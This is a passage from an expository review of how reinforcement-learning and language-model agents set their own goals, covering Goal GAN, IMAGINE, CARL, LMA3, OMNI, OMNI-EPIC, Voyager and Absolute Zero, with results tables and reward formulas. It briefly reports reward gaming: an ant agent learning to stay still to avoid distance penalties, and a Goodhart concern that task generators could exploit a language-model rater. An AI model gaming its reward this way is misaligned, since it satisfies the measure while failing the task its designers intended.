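The experimenters measured coverage, the average probability of success over all the goals the agent could reach. They tested the ant in an open square 10 metres wide and in a U-shaped maze, with ten random seeds each, and compared Goal GAN with four other training methods.

Goal GAN learned faster than all the other methods. Uniform sampling, which draws goals evenly from the whole space, did very poorly because the ant spent most attempts on points it couldn't reach. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal didn't solve this, since the ant learned to stay still to avoid further penalties. Asymmetric self-play and SAGG-RIAC did better. In asymmetric self-play, a second agent learns to set tasks just beyond the first one's ability, but it needs as many practice runs as the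 first. SAGG-RIAC, an older method from developmental robotics, divides the goal space into ever smaller regions and keeps returning to those it has already divided most, so it expands slowly.

Florensa and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty labels helped. When they trained the generator on every past goal regardless of label, the ant learned more slowly. In another comparison, they drew goals at random and kept only those that passed the difficulty test, which takes orders of magnitude more attempts. Goal GAN performed nearly as well even though only about 20% of the goals it generated were at the right difficulty, so a modest share of useful goals was evidently enough here.

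They also tried learning progress, which produced very similar learning in the ant tasks but required extra attempts to measure competence before and after each update. These tasks are a weak test of the difference between the two drives, which matters most when some goals depend on chance, like the bottle cap in the kitchen. Neither ant environment was built around such goals.

In another experiment, the agent was a point moving through a maze with several branching paths. Goals of the right difficulty therefore lay in several places at once, and Goal GAN tracked all of them. In the illustrated run, coverage rose from 0.014 after one round to 0.53 after 10, 0.78 after 30 and 0.98 after 100.

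The last experiment used spaces in which most goals are impossible. The point could move only within a thin strip, but goals could lie anywhere in a larger space. The strip took up 20% of the space in two dimensions, but only about one part in 4,300 in six. Uniform sampling got steadily worse as the experimenters added dimensions, while Goal GAN lost much less coverage because its generator learned to stay near the strip. However, an agent with the simple distance penalty did perfectly, because the best route was always a straight line. This is good evidence that Goal GAN can find a small feasible region, but the distance penalty would have been an easier solution for an engineer who knew the task.

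### The plane the designers chose

The ant observes 41 numbers, including its joint angles and velocities, and the designers wrote a function that reduces them to two coordinates. The ant can never aim to stand on two legs or wave a foot, because no pair of coordinates expresses such a goal. Florensa and colleagues describe their method as needing no prior knowledge of the environment. That is fair with regard to the walls, since the ant finds out for itself where it can go. But the designers knew that position was worth controlling, and they set the edges of the space and the distance that counts as success.

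Within this plane, Goal GAN can generate goals that the ant has not yet reached. Colas and colleagues state in their survey that agents of this kind can only sample goals from the region spanned by their past outcomes. This is slightly too strict for Goal GAN, because the added noise can move a goal outside that region. In the open square, the generated goals formed a ring around the starting point that widened as the ant learned to walk farther. Every goal in that ring was untried, but it was still a point in the space the designers had defined.

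Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023) found that Goal GAN was the least efficient of the existing goal samplers they tested in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. They compared samplers on eight tasks: four mazes, an ant in a maze and three robot-arm tasks with obstacles or difficult placements. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and hindsight relabelling, so the comparison was about how they chose goals. Castanet and colleagues blame Goal GAN's result on the instability of adversarial training and the generator's tendency to drift towards goals that no policy could reach.

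Castanet and colleagues' method, SVGG, learns to predict whether the agent will succeed at a goal. It maintains 100 candidate goals that move towards intermediate difficulty but repel one another so that they stay spread out. A separate model keeps them near outcomes the agent has already reached. When the experimenters added walls partway through training, SVGG regained its earlier best performance on the new layout, whereas Goal GAN levelled off below its own earlier best. SVGG did no better than its competitors in the ant maze and one of the arm tasks, and each comparison used only four seeds. Designers still have to choose the goal space. The researchers tested only spaces with a few dimensions and left image goals for later work.

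Other systems, such as RIG, did use images as goals. They represent each image as a point in a learned space, so their designers don't have to specify which coordinates matter. RIG's successor, Skew-Fit, favours images that the agent has rarely seen. But the network learns the space from pictures the agent has already taken, and points in it needn't correspond to anything a person would care about. Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues (2025) note in *Expedition & Expansion* that learned spaces widen the search but often match human intuitions poorly, which makes it hard to interpret what counts as new in them.

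### How IMAGINE learns what a sentence means

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) used sentences as goals. A picture specifies everything in the scene, so an agent with three red cats in front of it can't reach a picture of dogs and lions, however skilfully it moves. A sentence such as "grow any plant" leaves almost everything in the scene unspecified. An agent can also recombine parts of sentences into new goals.

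The IMAGINE agent acts in Playground, a flat square world built for the study. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. The agent can move around, grasp objects and make some of them grow. Animals grow if it brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture doesn't grow. The agent receives the type, colour, size and position of every object directly, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

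At the start, the agent knows no language. A second program, the social partner, plays the part of a parent. At the end of each episode, it uses short sentences such as "you grasp red cat" to describe what the agent has achieved. The agent removes the "you" and adds the rest to its set of known goals. Until the agent receives its first sentence, its goals are random strings of numbers.

IMAGINE learns its goal-achievement function, which judges whether a sentence is true of a scene, from the partner's descriptions of the final scenes of past episodes. Each sentence the partner spoke about a scene is a positive example, and each known sentence it left out is a negative one. Omitted sentences can be treated as false because the partner, by default, mentions everything true that it is allowed to mention.

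To judge a goal, the agent uses one network to turn the sentence into 100 numbers and another to check each object in the scene against them. The function returns 1 if at least one object passes. Because the same network checks every object, the agent can apply what it learned about growing lions to growing trees. It can also judge a sentence it has never heard, as long as the words are familiar, so it can train on goals the partner has never mentioned. During training, it relabels old experience by using the learned function to find other sentences that fit what happened.

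### Two substitutions worked by hand

The agent composes new goals by swapping interchangeable words in the sentences it knows. If two known sentences differ by exactly one word, it treats the two differing words as interchangeable. It keeps any result that isn't already a known goal.

Suppose the partner has said "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". These differ only in the first word, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It also knows "grasp green tree", so it can swap the verb to get "grow green tree". The partner has never described this outcome, but the agent can achieve it by bringing the tree some water.

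If the agent also knows "grasp red lamp", the same swap gives "grow red lamp", which is impossible. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the wording of the sentences, and both are equally well formed. Some of the sentences it produces don't make grammatical sense. For example, "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" make "any" and "red" interchangeable, so the rule turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

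Once the agent has heard every sentence the partner uses, the rule yields 136 new ones. Of these, 56 (41%) are achievable, though Colas and colleagues report 45%. The other 80 are impossible or ungrammatical.

IMAGINE comes closest to inventing goals, in the sense of describing outcomes the agent has never encountered. However, only the description is certain to be new, since the agent may already have watered a tree by accident. Its rule for composing goals also recombines words that the partner supplied. The partner never says "flower", so the agent can never set itself a goal about flowers.

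The IMAGINE agent chooses its next goal by drawing with equal probability from its known and its imagined goals, without considering novelty, difficulty or progress. The fixed parts of IMAGINE are therefore its rule for inventing goals and this even draw. Neither includes a higher score that pursuing the goals could raise, which complicates the question of whether invented goals are only means to a drive.

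### What imagined goals added

Playground has 256 achievable goals. Colas and colleagues tested agents on the 64 that the partner never describes, including growing any kind of plant, grasping a fly and grasping a red tree. The main comparisons used ten random seeds.

On goals that the partner does describe, agents succeeded in 95% of attempts in new scenes. On the 64 test goals, agents that practised only what the partner had described averaged 51% success just by generalising from similar sentences, compared with 76% for agents that imagined goals.

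Practicing an imagined goal can correct a skill, as happened with growing plants. The partner describes growing animals but never growing plants. Before imagining any goals, an agent asked to grow a plant brought it food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it started setting itself goals about growing plants, it brought water more and more often. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the learned goal-achievement function. The agent had learned from animals that "grow" means getting bigger, so it rewarded itself when a plant got bigger, and only water made plants bigger.

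Practice couldn't help the agents with flowers, because their goal-achievement function was inaccurate on sentences about flowers and the substitution rule couldn't produce any for them to practise.

The experimenters measured exploration by counting how often the agent did things that a person would recognise as purposeful. Imagination increased these counts for the test goals without reducing them for the goals the partner described. It also increased a separate count of attempts to feed or water furniture and supplies, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. These attempts can never succeed, so this last count measures the agent's willingness to try things rather than its discovery of new effects.

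The IMAGINE researchers then varied the imagined goals to find out which of their properties mattered. Coverage here means the share of the 64 test goals that the agent could imagine.

| Imagined goals | Coverage | Share achievable | Success on test goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the substitution rule | 87.5% | 41% | Higher |
| Half of those, chosen at random | About 44% | 41% | Higher |
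| From the rule, plus random strings of words | 87.5% | About 26% | No significant difference |
| Exactly the test goals | 100% | 100% | Higher, about equal to the rule |
| Only random strings of words | Near 0 | Near 0 | No significant difference |

The rule did as well as a perfect supply of goals even though more than half of its products were useless. Halving the number of imagined goals still left a clear benefit, partly because practice spread to similar goals. Among the tasks of growing plants, agents did about as well on those they hadn't imagined as on those they had. But when random strings diluted the useful goals to about a quarter, the benefit for success was no longer detectable. (Even then, the agents tried more of the test interactions than agents without imagination did.)

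IMAGINE samples evenly from all the goals it has imagined, so it wastes effort throughout training on bad ones such as growing lamps. Colas and colleagues suggest using learning progress to steer the agent away from them. They also suggest training several goal-achievement functions at once and dropping goals on which they disagree, because the functions have little basis for agreeing on a meaningless sentence. They tested neither idea in this study.

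The benefit of imagination also depended on the structure of the policy. In the main version, the policy processes each object with the same network, much as the goal-achievement function does. When the experimenters replaced it with a network that processed the whole scene at once, success on the test goals fell to 15% with imagination and 17% without. An imagined goal is only useful if the agent can connect it to what it already knows, and the designers built in much of that connection by assuming that all objects have the same kinds of features.

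### How much the social partner supplies

Before each episode, the agent chooses a goal and tells the partner, which arranges the scene to make that goal attainable. If the goal is to grasp a red cat, the partner includes a red cat, and if the goal is to grow a green tree, it includes a green tree and some water. The remaining objects are random.

This help may account for part of the result with plants. When the agent sets itself the goal of growing a plant, the partner always supplies water, and food appears only if it happens to be the random object. The partner therefore makes most of the choice between food and water, and the agent gets far more practice with water, the right supply. The agent's goal-achievement function still has to detect that the plant grew.

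The partner describes results that its programmers defined as "meaningful", and the agent builds all its goals from those descriptions. Colas and colleagues consider this a strength, because people find it easier to describe what has happened than to write a reward function in advance. But it also means that IMAGINE learns what is interesting from someone else.

An agent with imagination can do without most of the partner's descriptions. In runs with five seeds, agents with imagination whose partner was present in a random 10% of episodes did about as well on the test goals as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. When the partner was present for the first 10% of episodes and then left for good, agents with imagination did significantly better than agents without it whose partner was always present. In another variant, the partner gave only one true and one false description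 per episode, and agents with imagination again matched agents without it that received full descriptions. These tests reduced only the descriptions, and the experimenters report no test in which the partner stopped arranging the scene.

### Where the approach stands with CARL

Colas and colleagues left out pre-trained language models because they wanted to model a child who starts without language. Later systems used such models to propose goals, so IMAGINE's substitution rule is now mainly of historical interest. The older idea of an agent that draws goals from a fixed range and learns to reach them is still in use. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) applied it to artificial life with a system called CARL.

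CARL acts on Lenia, a simulated grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell adds up the values around it, weighted by distance. Its own value rises if the sum is near a certain number and falls otherwise. Some settings of this rule produce solitons, compact patterns that hold together and often glide across the grid like small organisms. Solitons are hard to control because the same sort of random disturbance can turn one, dissolve it, make it spread over the whole grid or change it into another stable pattern, as Cvjetko and colleagues illustrate on a companion website.

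At each step, CARL can add a little material at one spot, remove a little, or do nothing. Its goal for an episode has three parts, each drawn uniformly from a range or list that the designers fixed:

- a target mass τ between 0 and 200, where mass M is the sum of all the cell values;
- a cost c between 0 and 0.2 for every intervention;
- one of 85 update rules for the world.

The reward at each step, for a grid with N cells, is

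reward = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c (if CARL intervenes).

The training grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. If the mass is 41 units off target, CARL loses about 0.1 per step, and with c = 0.1 it loses the same amount again whenever it intervenes. It therefore loses less by building a pattern of the right mass that maintains itself than by constantly adjusting the mass. A soliton is such a pattern, although neither the goal nor the reward specifies solitons.

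To find out whether CARL had made any solitons, the experimenters let the final grid of each episode run for 5,000 steps without interference. They counted a soliton if some mass remained but filled less than 10% of the grid's capacity. CARL produced solitons more often, and under more of the update rules, than simple strategies such as doing nothing, acting at random, or adding and removing material according to the total mass. When the target mass was high, it sometimes made several solitons whose masses added up to the target. It also made solitons under rules it hadn't trained on, though its success varied widely between rules.

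Cvjetko and colleagues speculate that varying the cost of intervention was crucial during training. In the finished agent, the cost made little difference to how often solitons formed.

A second agent learned to steer solitons that the first had found. The experimenters scored it by how closely a soliton's movement matched the target direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for movement at right angles to the target. The average was 0.91 for familiar directions, whether the soliton was familiar or new. It fell to 0.81 for familiar solitons and new directions, and to 0.76 when both were new. People could also choose the goals themselves, and they used the agent to guide a soliton through a maze by changing the target direction as the soliton moved. The agent had never trained with changing goals, but it kept the soliton intact through several turns. Collisions with the maze walls could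 still destroy the soliton.

All of CARL's goals are untried points in a space given in advance, and its sampler is simpler than Goal GAN's because it ignores difficulty. The novelty is in the outcomes, because CARL's designers listed the goals but couldn't list the patterns that would satisfy them. An agent can evidently find things its designers didn't foresee without inventing any new kind of goal. Playground is nearly the reverse, since its designers could list every achievable outcome beforehand and their agent composed goals that nobody had given it.

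The designers still gave it a lot of guidance. They selected the 85 rules because earlier work had found diverse solitons under them, and they chose total mass as the target because they understood how Lenia behaves. Cvjetko and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, actions and observations all encode knowledge of what makes the system interesting. To reduce this dependence, they suggest intrinsic rewards, goal samplers that adapt to the agent, and automatic task design. Goal GAN already had a sampler that adapts to the agent's ability in 2018, but on its own such a sampler would only choose better among the masses, costs and rules that the designers had listed.

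## How LMA3, OMNI and Voyager use language models to set goals

A kitchen robot arm whose goals are sentences will never run out of things to learn. It can open the drawer by 10 centimetres, then by 11, then by 12, and if each new distance takes a little practice, the arm makes real learning progress every time. None of these goals is impossible, random or already mastered, so a drive for learning progress won't filter them out, even though they barely differ. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely.

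A novelty bonus doesn't help, because every arrangement of the forks is new. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any formula would help. They cite Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless results that differ only on the surface. They instead ask a language model which goals are interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on huge amounts of their writing should have learned some of their judgement.

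A language model could also replace the programmed partner that gave IMAGINE its sentences. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) suggested that a pretrained model could give such agents "culturally-accumulated common sense".

### LMA3, where one model describes, proposes and judges

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built an agent on this idea and called it LMA3. It acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of 30 to 50 available commands, such as slicing a potato. The game gives it no goals or rewards. ChatGPT, in its version of March 2023, does three jobs:

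1. As the relabeller, it reads the record of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent happened to achieve, with the step at which it achieved each one.
2. As the goal generator, it reads the record of the last episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached. It then proposes a more ambitious goal, along with two to four known goals that lead up to it.
3. As the goal-achievement function, it reads the record again and decides whether the agent reached the ambitious goal, the smaller goals and the goals on the relabeller's list.

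The goal generator is used only after 4,000 episodes. Until then, the agent samples its goals evenly from those the relabeller has found. Because the kitchen is identical in every episode, the agent can use a crude learning method: it stores the shortest series of commands that has achieved each goal and replays it. It explores by chaining these series together, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then acting at random.

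LMA3's intrinsic drive consists of the adjectives in its prompts and the worked examples that accompany them, with no formula to rank the goals. The relabeller is prompted for the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" achievements, and the generator is prompted for "a new, interesting, or creative goal". Colas and colleagues leave the use of learning progress to future work.

LMA3 produced about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. Many of them must describe the same behaviour, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as separate goals. A better test of its skills used 69 cooking and handling tasks that the experimenters had written without showing them to the agent. They searched the agent's stored command sequences with an exact test of success and found a working sequence for 98% of the tasks, although the agent had often completed a task without labelling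 what it had done.

The variety of goals depended heavily on the human-written examples in the relabeller's prompt. It rose sharply when the experimenters replaced 11 plain examples, such as roasting a white onion, with more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time. Switching on the goal generator, which invents new goals, added only a little more variety. The generator's complex goals were nearly all recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to a game that offers little else to do.

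ChatGPT also made mistakes as a judge. In 100 episodes that people also labelled, it missed 9% of the real successes and accepted 9% of the failures. Accepting failures matters more when success is rare. If an agent reaches 20 of 100 goals, a judge with these error rates will report about 18 real successes and 7 false ones, so more than a quarter of the reported successes will be false. Because LMA3 keeps only the shortest series of commands for each goal, a false success can displace a longer series that worked.

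### OMNI filters learning progress through a language model

Zhang and colleagues kept learning progress and used the language model as a filter. OMNI first gives each task a weight that increases with the recent absolute change in the agent's success rate. It then applies this rule:

sampling weight(g) = progress weight(g) × 1, if the language model considers g interesting

sampling weight(g) = progress weight(g) × 0.001, if the language model considers g boring

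Finally, OMNI rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the kitchen arm has a progress weight of 0.6 for opening the drawer by 11 centimetres and 0.2 for putting a spoon in the drawer. Based on progress alone, the arm would choose the first goal three times out of four. If the language model labels the first goal boring, that goal's weight falls to 0.0006, and the arm chooses it about 3 times in 1,000.

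To sort the tasks, the algorithm first labels the one with the highest success rate as interesting. It then prompts the model to pick out which of the remaining tasks are boring in comparison, sets those aside, and repeats the procedure with the tasks that are left. The model therefore only has to compare tasks, without defining what is interesting in general. For example, it can label opening the drawer by 11 centimetres as boring for an arm that can already open it by 10.

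The first test was in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game that Lidayan and colleagues later used to compare people with agents. Zhang and colleagues took 15 gathering and crafting tasks as the interesting ones. They added 90 boring variants, such as "collect 2 wood", and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. The language model was GPT-3. These are the median results of ten runs, where the agent has learned a task if it succeeds at least 20% of the time:

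| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress alone | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% |

Although OMNI rarely practised the boring tasks, it learned more of them too, probably because an agent must collect plenty of wood before it can make a stone pickaxe. OMNI was also tested in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks built from instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. It learned 8 tasks there, compared with 4 for learning progress alone and 1 for random choice.

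These two experiments test a narrow kind of judgement, recognising near-duplicate tasks, which is easier than knowing what is worth learning. The experimenters decided in advance that numerical repeats were boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 solved examples in which repeats of a mastered task were labelled "False". GPT-3 picked up the distinction so well that agents did almost as well with its judgements as with a perfect filter. It also handled synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood") and pairs of tasks joined together.

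In a third experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself for an agent in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. It read lists of what the agent could and couldn't do, then proposed new tasks and wrote the conditions for success in code. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone and none when they were chosen at random. It is hard to attribute the gap to interestingness, because the other two methods drew from random tasks that were mostly far too difficult. The experiment does show that GPT-4 could propose tasks the agent was able to learn.

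OMNI's drive is partly in code, which measures progress, and partly in GPT-4 prompts, which state an "ultimate goal". In the kitchen, that goal is "to learn as many interestingly different tasks as possible". The BabyAI version adds that the skills should prepare the agent for things that someone might ask it to do. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method. A task generator trained to get high ratings from the language model might eventually find tasks that the model rates highly and people don't, so they suggest correcting the model with human feedback.

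### OMNI-EPIC writes the surroundings as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that a language model writes both the task and the world in which the agent practises. The agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can turn, jump and move forwards or backwards.

The system keeps an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, finds the most similar ones, and asks a language model for a new task that is interesting and within reach. A language model then writes Python code for the objects, the reward and the test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to repair it. The system also compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing. The robot then trains on the task, starting from the policy for a similar one. If the robot fails, the language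 model can make the task easier.

In one run, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two into a new task, which the robot also learned. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left boxes out of later platform tasks. The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed at 6. Faldor and colleagues also show a longer run of 200 widely varied tasks, but in that run they skipped the training and assumed that the robot would succeed at every task.

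OMNI-EPIC separates the reward that trains the robot from the test that decides whether it succeeded. For running forwards, the reward can encourage speed and a natural rhythm, while the test only checks how far the robot got. The robot never trains on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit it. Even so, the test's results matched the judgments of 50 human participants only 72.7% of the time.

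Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with a version that didn't prompt the language model for interesting tasks or check whether tasks were interesting. The full system produced more varied tasks, judging by how widely their descriptions and code spread out in a standard text-comparison model. It also produced more tasks that were new, solvable and interesting, but a language model judged which ones were interesting, which favours the full system. The reduced version is called "Learning Progress Only", which is misleading because neither version calculates learning progress. The language model is given the robot's successes and failures and predicts what the robot could learn next, so it estimates difficulty as well as interest.

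### What Voyager's prompt asks for

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does not train a model. Its agent plays Minecraft, an open-world game with no fixed ending, through programs that call ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting. GPT-4 proposes the goals, writes the programs and judges the results. The agent stores everything it learns outside GPT-4, as a list of past tasks and a library of programs.

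The prompt for choosing goals opens with an overall aim, written as if the player were speaking to an assistant. The player wants to "discover as many diverse things as possible", to complete a wide range of tasks and to be the world's best at Minecraft. Next come the details of the situation, such as the player's inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, and the tasks completed and failed so far. (Some details, such as health and hunger, appear only after 15 completed tasks, so that the player begins with the basics.) The prompt then sets rules for the next task:

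- It must be a single short phrase in a form such as "Mine [quantity] [block]".
- It should not be too hard for the player's current resources and skills.
- It should be novel and interesting, which means looking for rare resources, making better equipment and not repeating things without need.
- It must not involve building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to keep exploring.
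- It must not involve placing, building, planting or trading, because Voyager can't see the screen and so can't check the result.

The last rule excludes much of what people do in Minecraft. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later study of what visual input could add to Voyager, describes the prompt as focused on collecting resources from wood to diamond. The prompt never spells out that sequence, but a player who looks for rare resources and better materials will follow it. Voyager's progress through the game's tools therefore roughly follows the prompt's instructions.

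Once GPT-4 has proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel, Voyager works on it as follows:

1. It retrieves the five most relevant programs from its skill library.
2. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the old ones, and the game runs it.
3. Error messages and reports from the game, such as being two planks short, go back to GPT-4.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 compares the player's state with the task and decides whether the program succeeded. If it failed, this critic suggests what to change.
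5. After a success, the program joins the library, filed under a description of what it does. After four failed rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and asks for another.

Voyager's critic, which serves as its goal-achievement function, sometimes made mistakes, such as when it did not count a piece of spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. The goal-setter occasionally set a "copper sword" as a goal, although the item did not exist in the game. IMAGINE's goal of growing a lamp was a similar error.

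### How far Voyager got

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the methods Wang and colleagues compared it with, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The next table gives the average, over three runs, of the number of rounds each method needed to reach a new level of tools. AutoGPT is a program that has a language model break a large goal into smaller ones.

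| Tool level | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | Never | Never |

The skill library made little difference at first, but without it Voyager's discoveries levelled off. The library also helped in a new world, where the player started with nothing and the experimenters set four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed all four in every attempt, in 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once.

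Wang and colleagues also removed other parts one at a time. Voyager found 93% fewer items when its tasks came in a random order, and 73% fewer without the critic. A hand-designed list of tasks also did worse than GPT-4's choices, partly because it didn't adapt to the player's situation. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

The comparison with other methods is weak because Wang and colleagues had to adapt them from text tasks and did only three runs. The test with randomly ordered tasks is more informative because it changed only the source of the goals. Many items in Minecraft require earlier ones, so a player given tasks in the wrong order gets stuck. GPT-4 could supply a good order because it had been trained on a lot of text about the game. Wang and colleagues also gave it an optional Minecraft encyclopedia, which they expected to help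 more in subjects its training hadn't covered. They did not test Voyager in a game that nobody had written about.

### Models that train on the tasks they propose

The 2023 results are dated because the language models behind them were much weaker than current ones. The 2023 systems also did not train the language model. In later systems, the model that proposes tasks can learn from those tasks.

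In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to set coding problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. Running the program in Python shows whether the answer is right, so no language model has to judge it.

To score a proposed problem, the system has the model attempt it several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

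proposer reward = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

proposer reward = 1 − s, otherwise.

The model receives a penalty instead of this reward if its response is badly formatted (−1) or well formatted but wrong (−0.5). A proposal counts as well formatted only if it yields a valid problem. When the model tries to solve a problem, it receives 1 for a correct answer and the same penalties otherwise.

Suppose the model attempts each problem eight times. The proposer earns 0.875 for a problem the model solves once, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and nothing for one it never solves. This reward favours harder problems than Goal GAN did, which treated all goals between its two thresholds alike, or than the formula C × (1 − C) does, which is highest at a success rate of one half. But if the model has only a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail all eight times and the proposer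 will earn nothing. For a true success rate of p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

Zhao and colleagues describe the model as proposing tasks that maximise its own learning progress. However, the reward measures how hard a problem is now and does not compare performance before and after practice. Each proposal to toss the bottle cap would still earn about 0.5, however long the arm had been tossing it. Problems with a fixed answer do not have this flaw.

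After this training, a code-specialised model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 15.2 points on mathematics tests, and a general model of the same size gained 10.9, although both were trained only on coding problems. Models trained on coding problems from experts gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues use "zero data" to describe only the last stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text, and the researchers chose the kinds of problem. They also noticed that one Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, and they call for more work on safety in this kind of training.

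Absolute Zero also ties the drive more closely to the agent than the older systems did. In the kitchen arm, the drive picks goals and the policy learns only to reach them. Voyager's prompt gives GPT-4 an aim, but no training rewards GPT-4 for pursuing it. Absolute Zero trains a single network with rewards for both choosing good problems and solving them.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) brings self-set tasks to three-dimensional games. The agent is a version of the Gemini language model that sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It was trained mostly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that people had mainly suggested. In a later self-improvement stage, Gemini proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve and scores its attempts. Commercial games rarely expose the information needed to check exactly whether a task has been completed,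 so SIMA 2, like LMA3, relies on a language model's judgment. The developers also tried SIMA 2 in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes on request. They suggest that combining the two could one day let an agent keep learning in an endless supply of new worlds, much as OMNI-EPIC aimed to do by generating environments as code.

### When the drive is a sentence

The systems differ in who does each job and in where their designers put the drive.

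| System | Proposes goals | Judges success | Drive | Where the drive is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | New, interesting or creative goals | Prompts |
| OMNI | The experimenters' list, or GPT-4 | The game, or conditions that GPT-4 writes | Learning progress, filtered for interest | Code and prompts |
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model | Code that a language model writes | Tasks that are interesting and within reach | Prompts |
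| Voyager | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Diverse discoveries and becoming the best player | Prompt |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python | Problems the model solves only sometimes | Reward formula |

A designer can change a written drive by editing a line, without retraining anything, but the wording doesn't fully determine which goals the agent will prefer. A formula for learning progress gives the same ranking whenever it gets the same numbers, while words like "diverse" and "best player" need interpreting. They can also conflict, since a player who wants variety might collect every kind of flower while one who wants to be the best goes straight for diamonds. Voyager's prompt has no rule for resolving such conflicts, so the outcome depends on GPT-4's training.

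OMNI assumes that training has given models a human sense of what is interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They gave five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a text version of the potion game from the study of latent learning progress, and compared them with the 175 people who had played the original. Each model played 50 times. The people explored the potions gradually and differed considerably from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as university students, helped only a little.

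This finding is good evidence against treating a model's choices as a substitute for a person's, at least for the models of that time. It is weaker evidence against OMNI, because the model in the potion game had to choose a goal and then achieve it, while OMNI shows a model a list of skills and asks what would add to them. OMNI's results in Crafter also only require the model to recognize repetition. But the finding is a problem for any system that relies on a language model to keep its goals varied without being told how. It is also consistent with LMA3, whose goals became much more varied after people rewrote the examples.

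### The objection that the goals come from human text

If GPT-4 was trained on thousands of accounts of people making iron tools, its proposal to make an iron pickaxe looks more like recall than invention. Voyager's path from wood to diamond is the one players usually take, and LMA3's ambitious goals were mostly recipes. On this view, using a language model replaces the designer's list of goals with a much longer list written by other people.

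Faldor and colleagues gave three answers to this objection to OMNI-EPIC. They argued that tasks resembling the training data would still be useful for learning, reported finding no identical environments in an online search, and said they expect that longer runs could keep producing new ones. In the first answer, they concede the point about invention. The second rules out exact copies but not recombinations of familiar parts, and the third is a prediction they did not test.

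A more ambitious reply is that people get their goals from others too. Colas and colleagues point out that we learn goals such as clapping to encourage someone, finishing college or playing the piano from the people around us. They build on *Language and culture internalization for human-like autotelic AI* (2022), by Colas, Karch, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer. They argue that an agent that learned alone could not be expected to arrive at goals that people care about. It first has to learn a culture's goals, and can then change them, combine them and perhaps pass new ones back. They present the language model in LMA3 as a crude stand-in for this cultural transmission.

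The reply succeeds against the simplest form of the objection. If borrowing a goal from their culture meant that people had not set it themselves, hardly anyone would ever have set a goal. Nobody told Voyager to make an iron pickaxe at that moment, with those items in its inventory, so the goal was still invented in the sense that no person assigned it.

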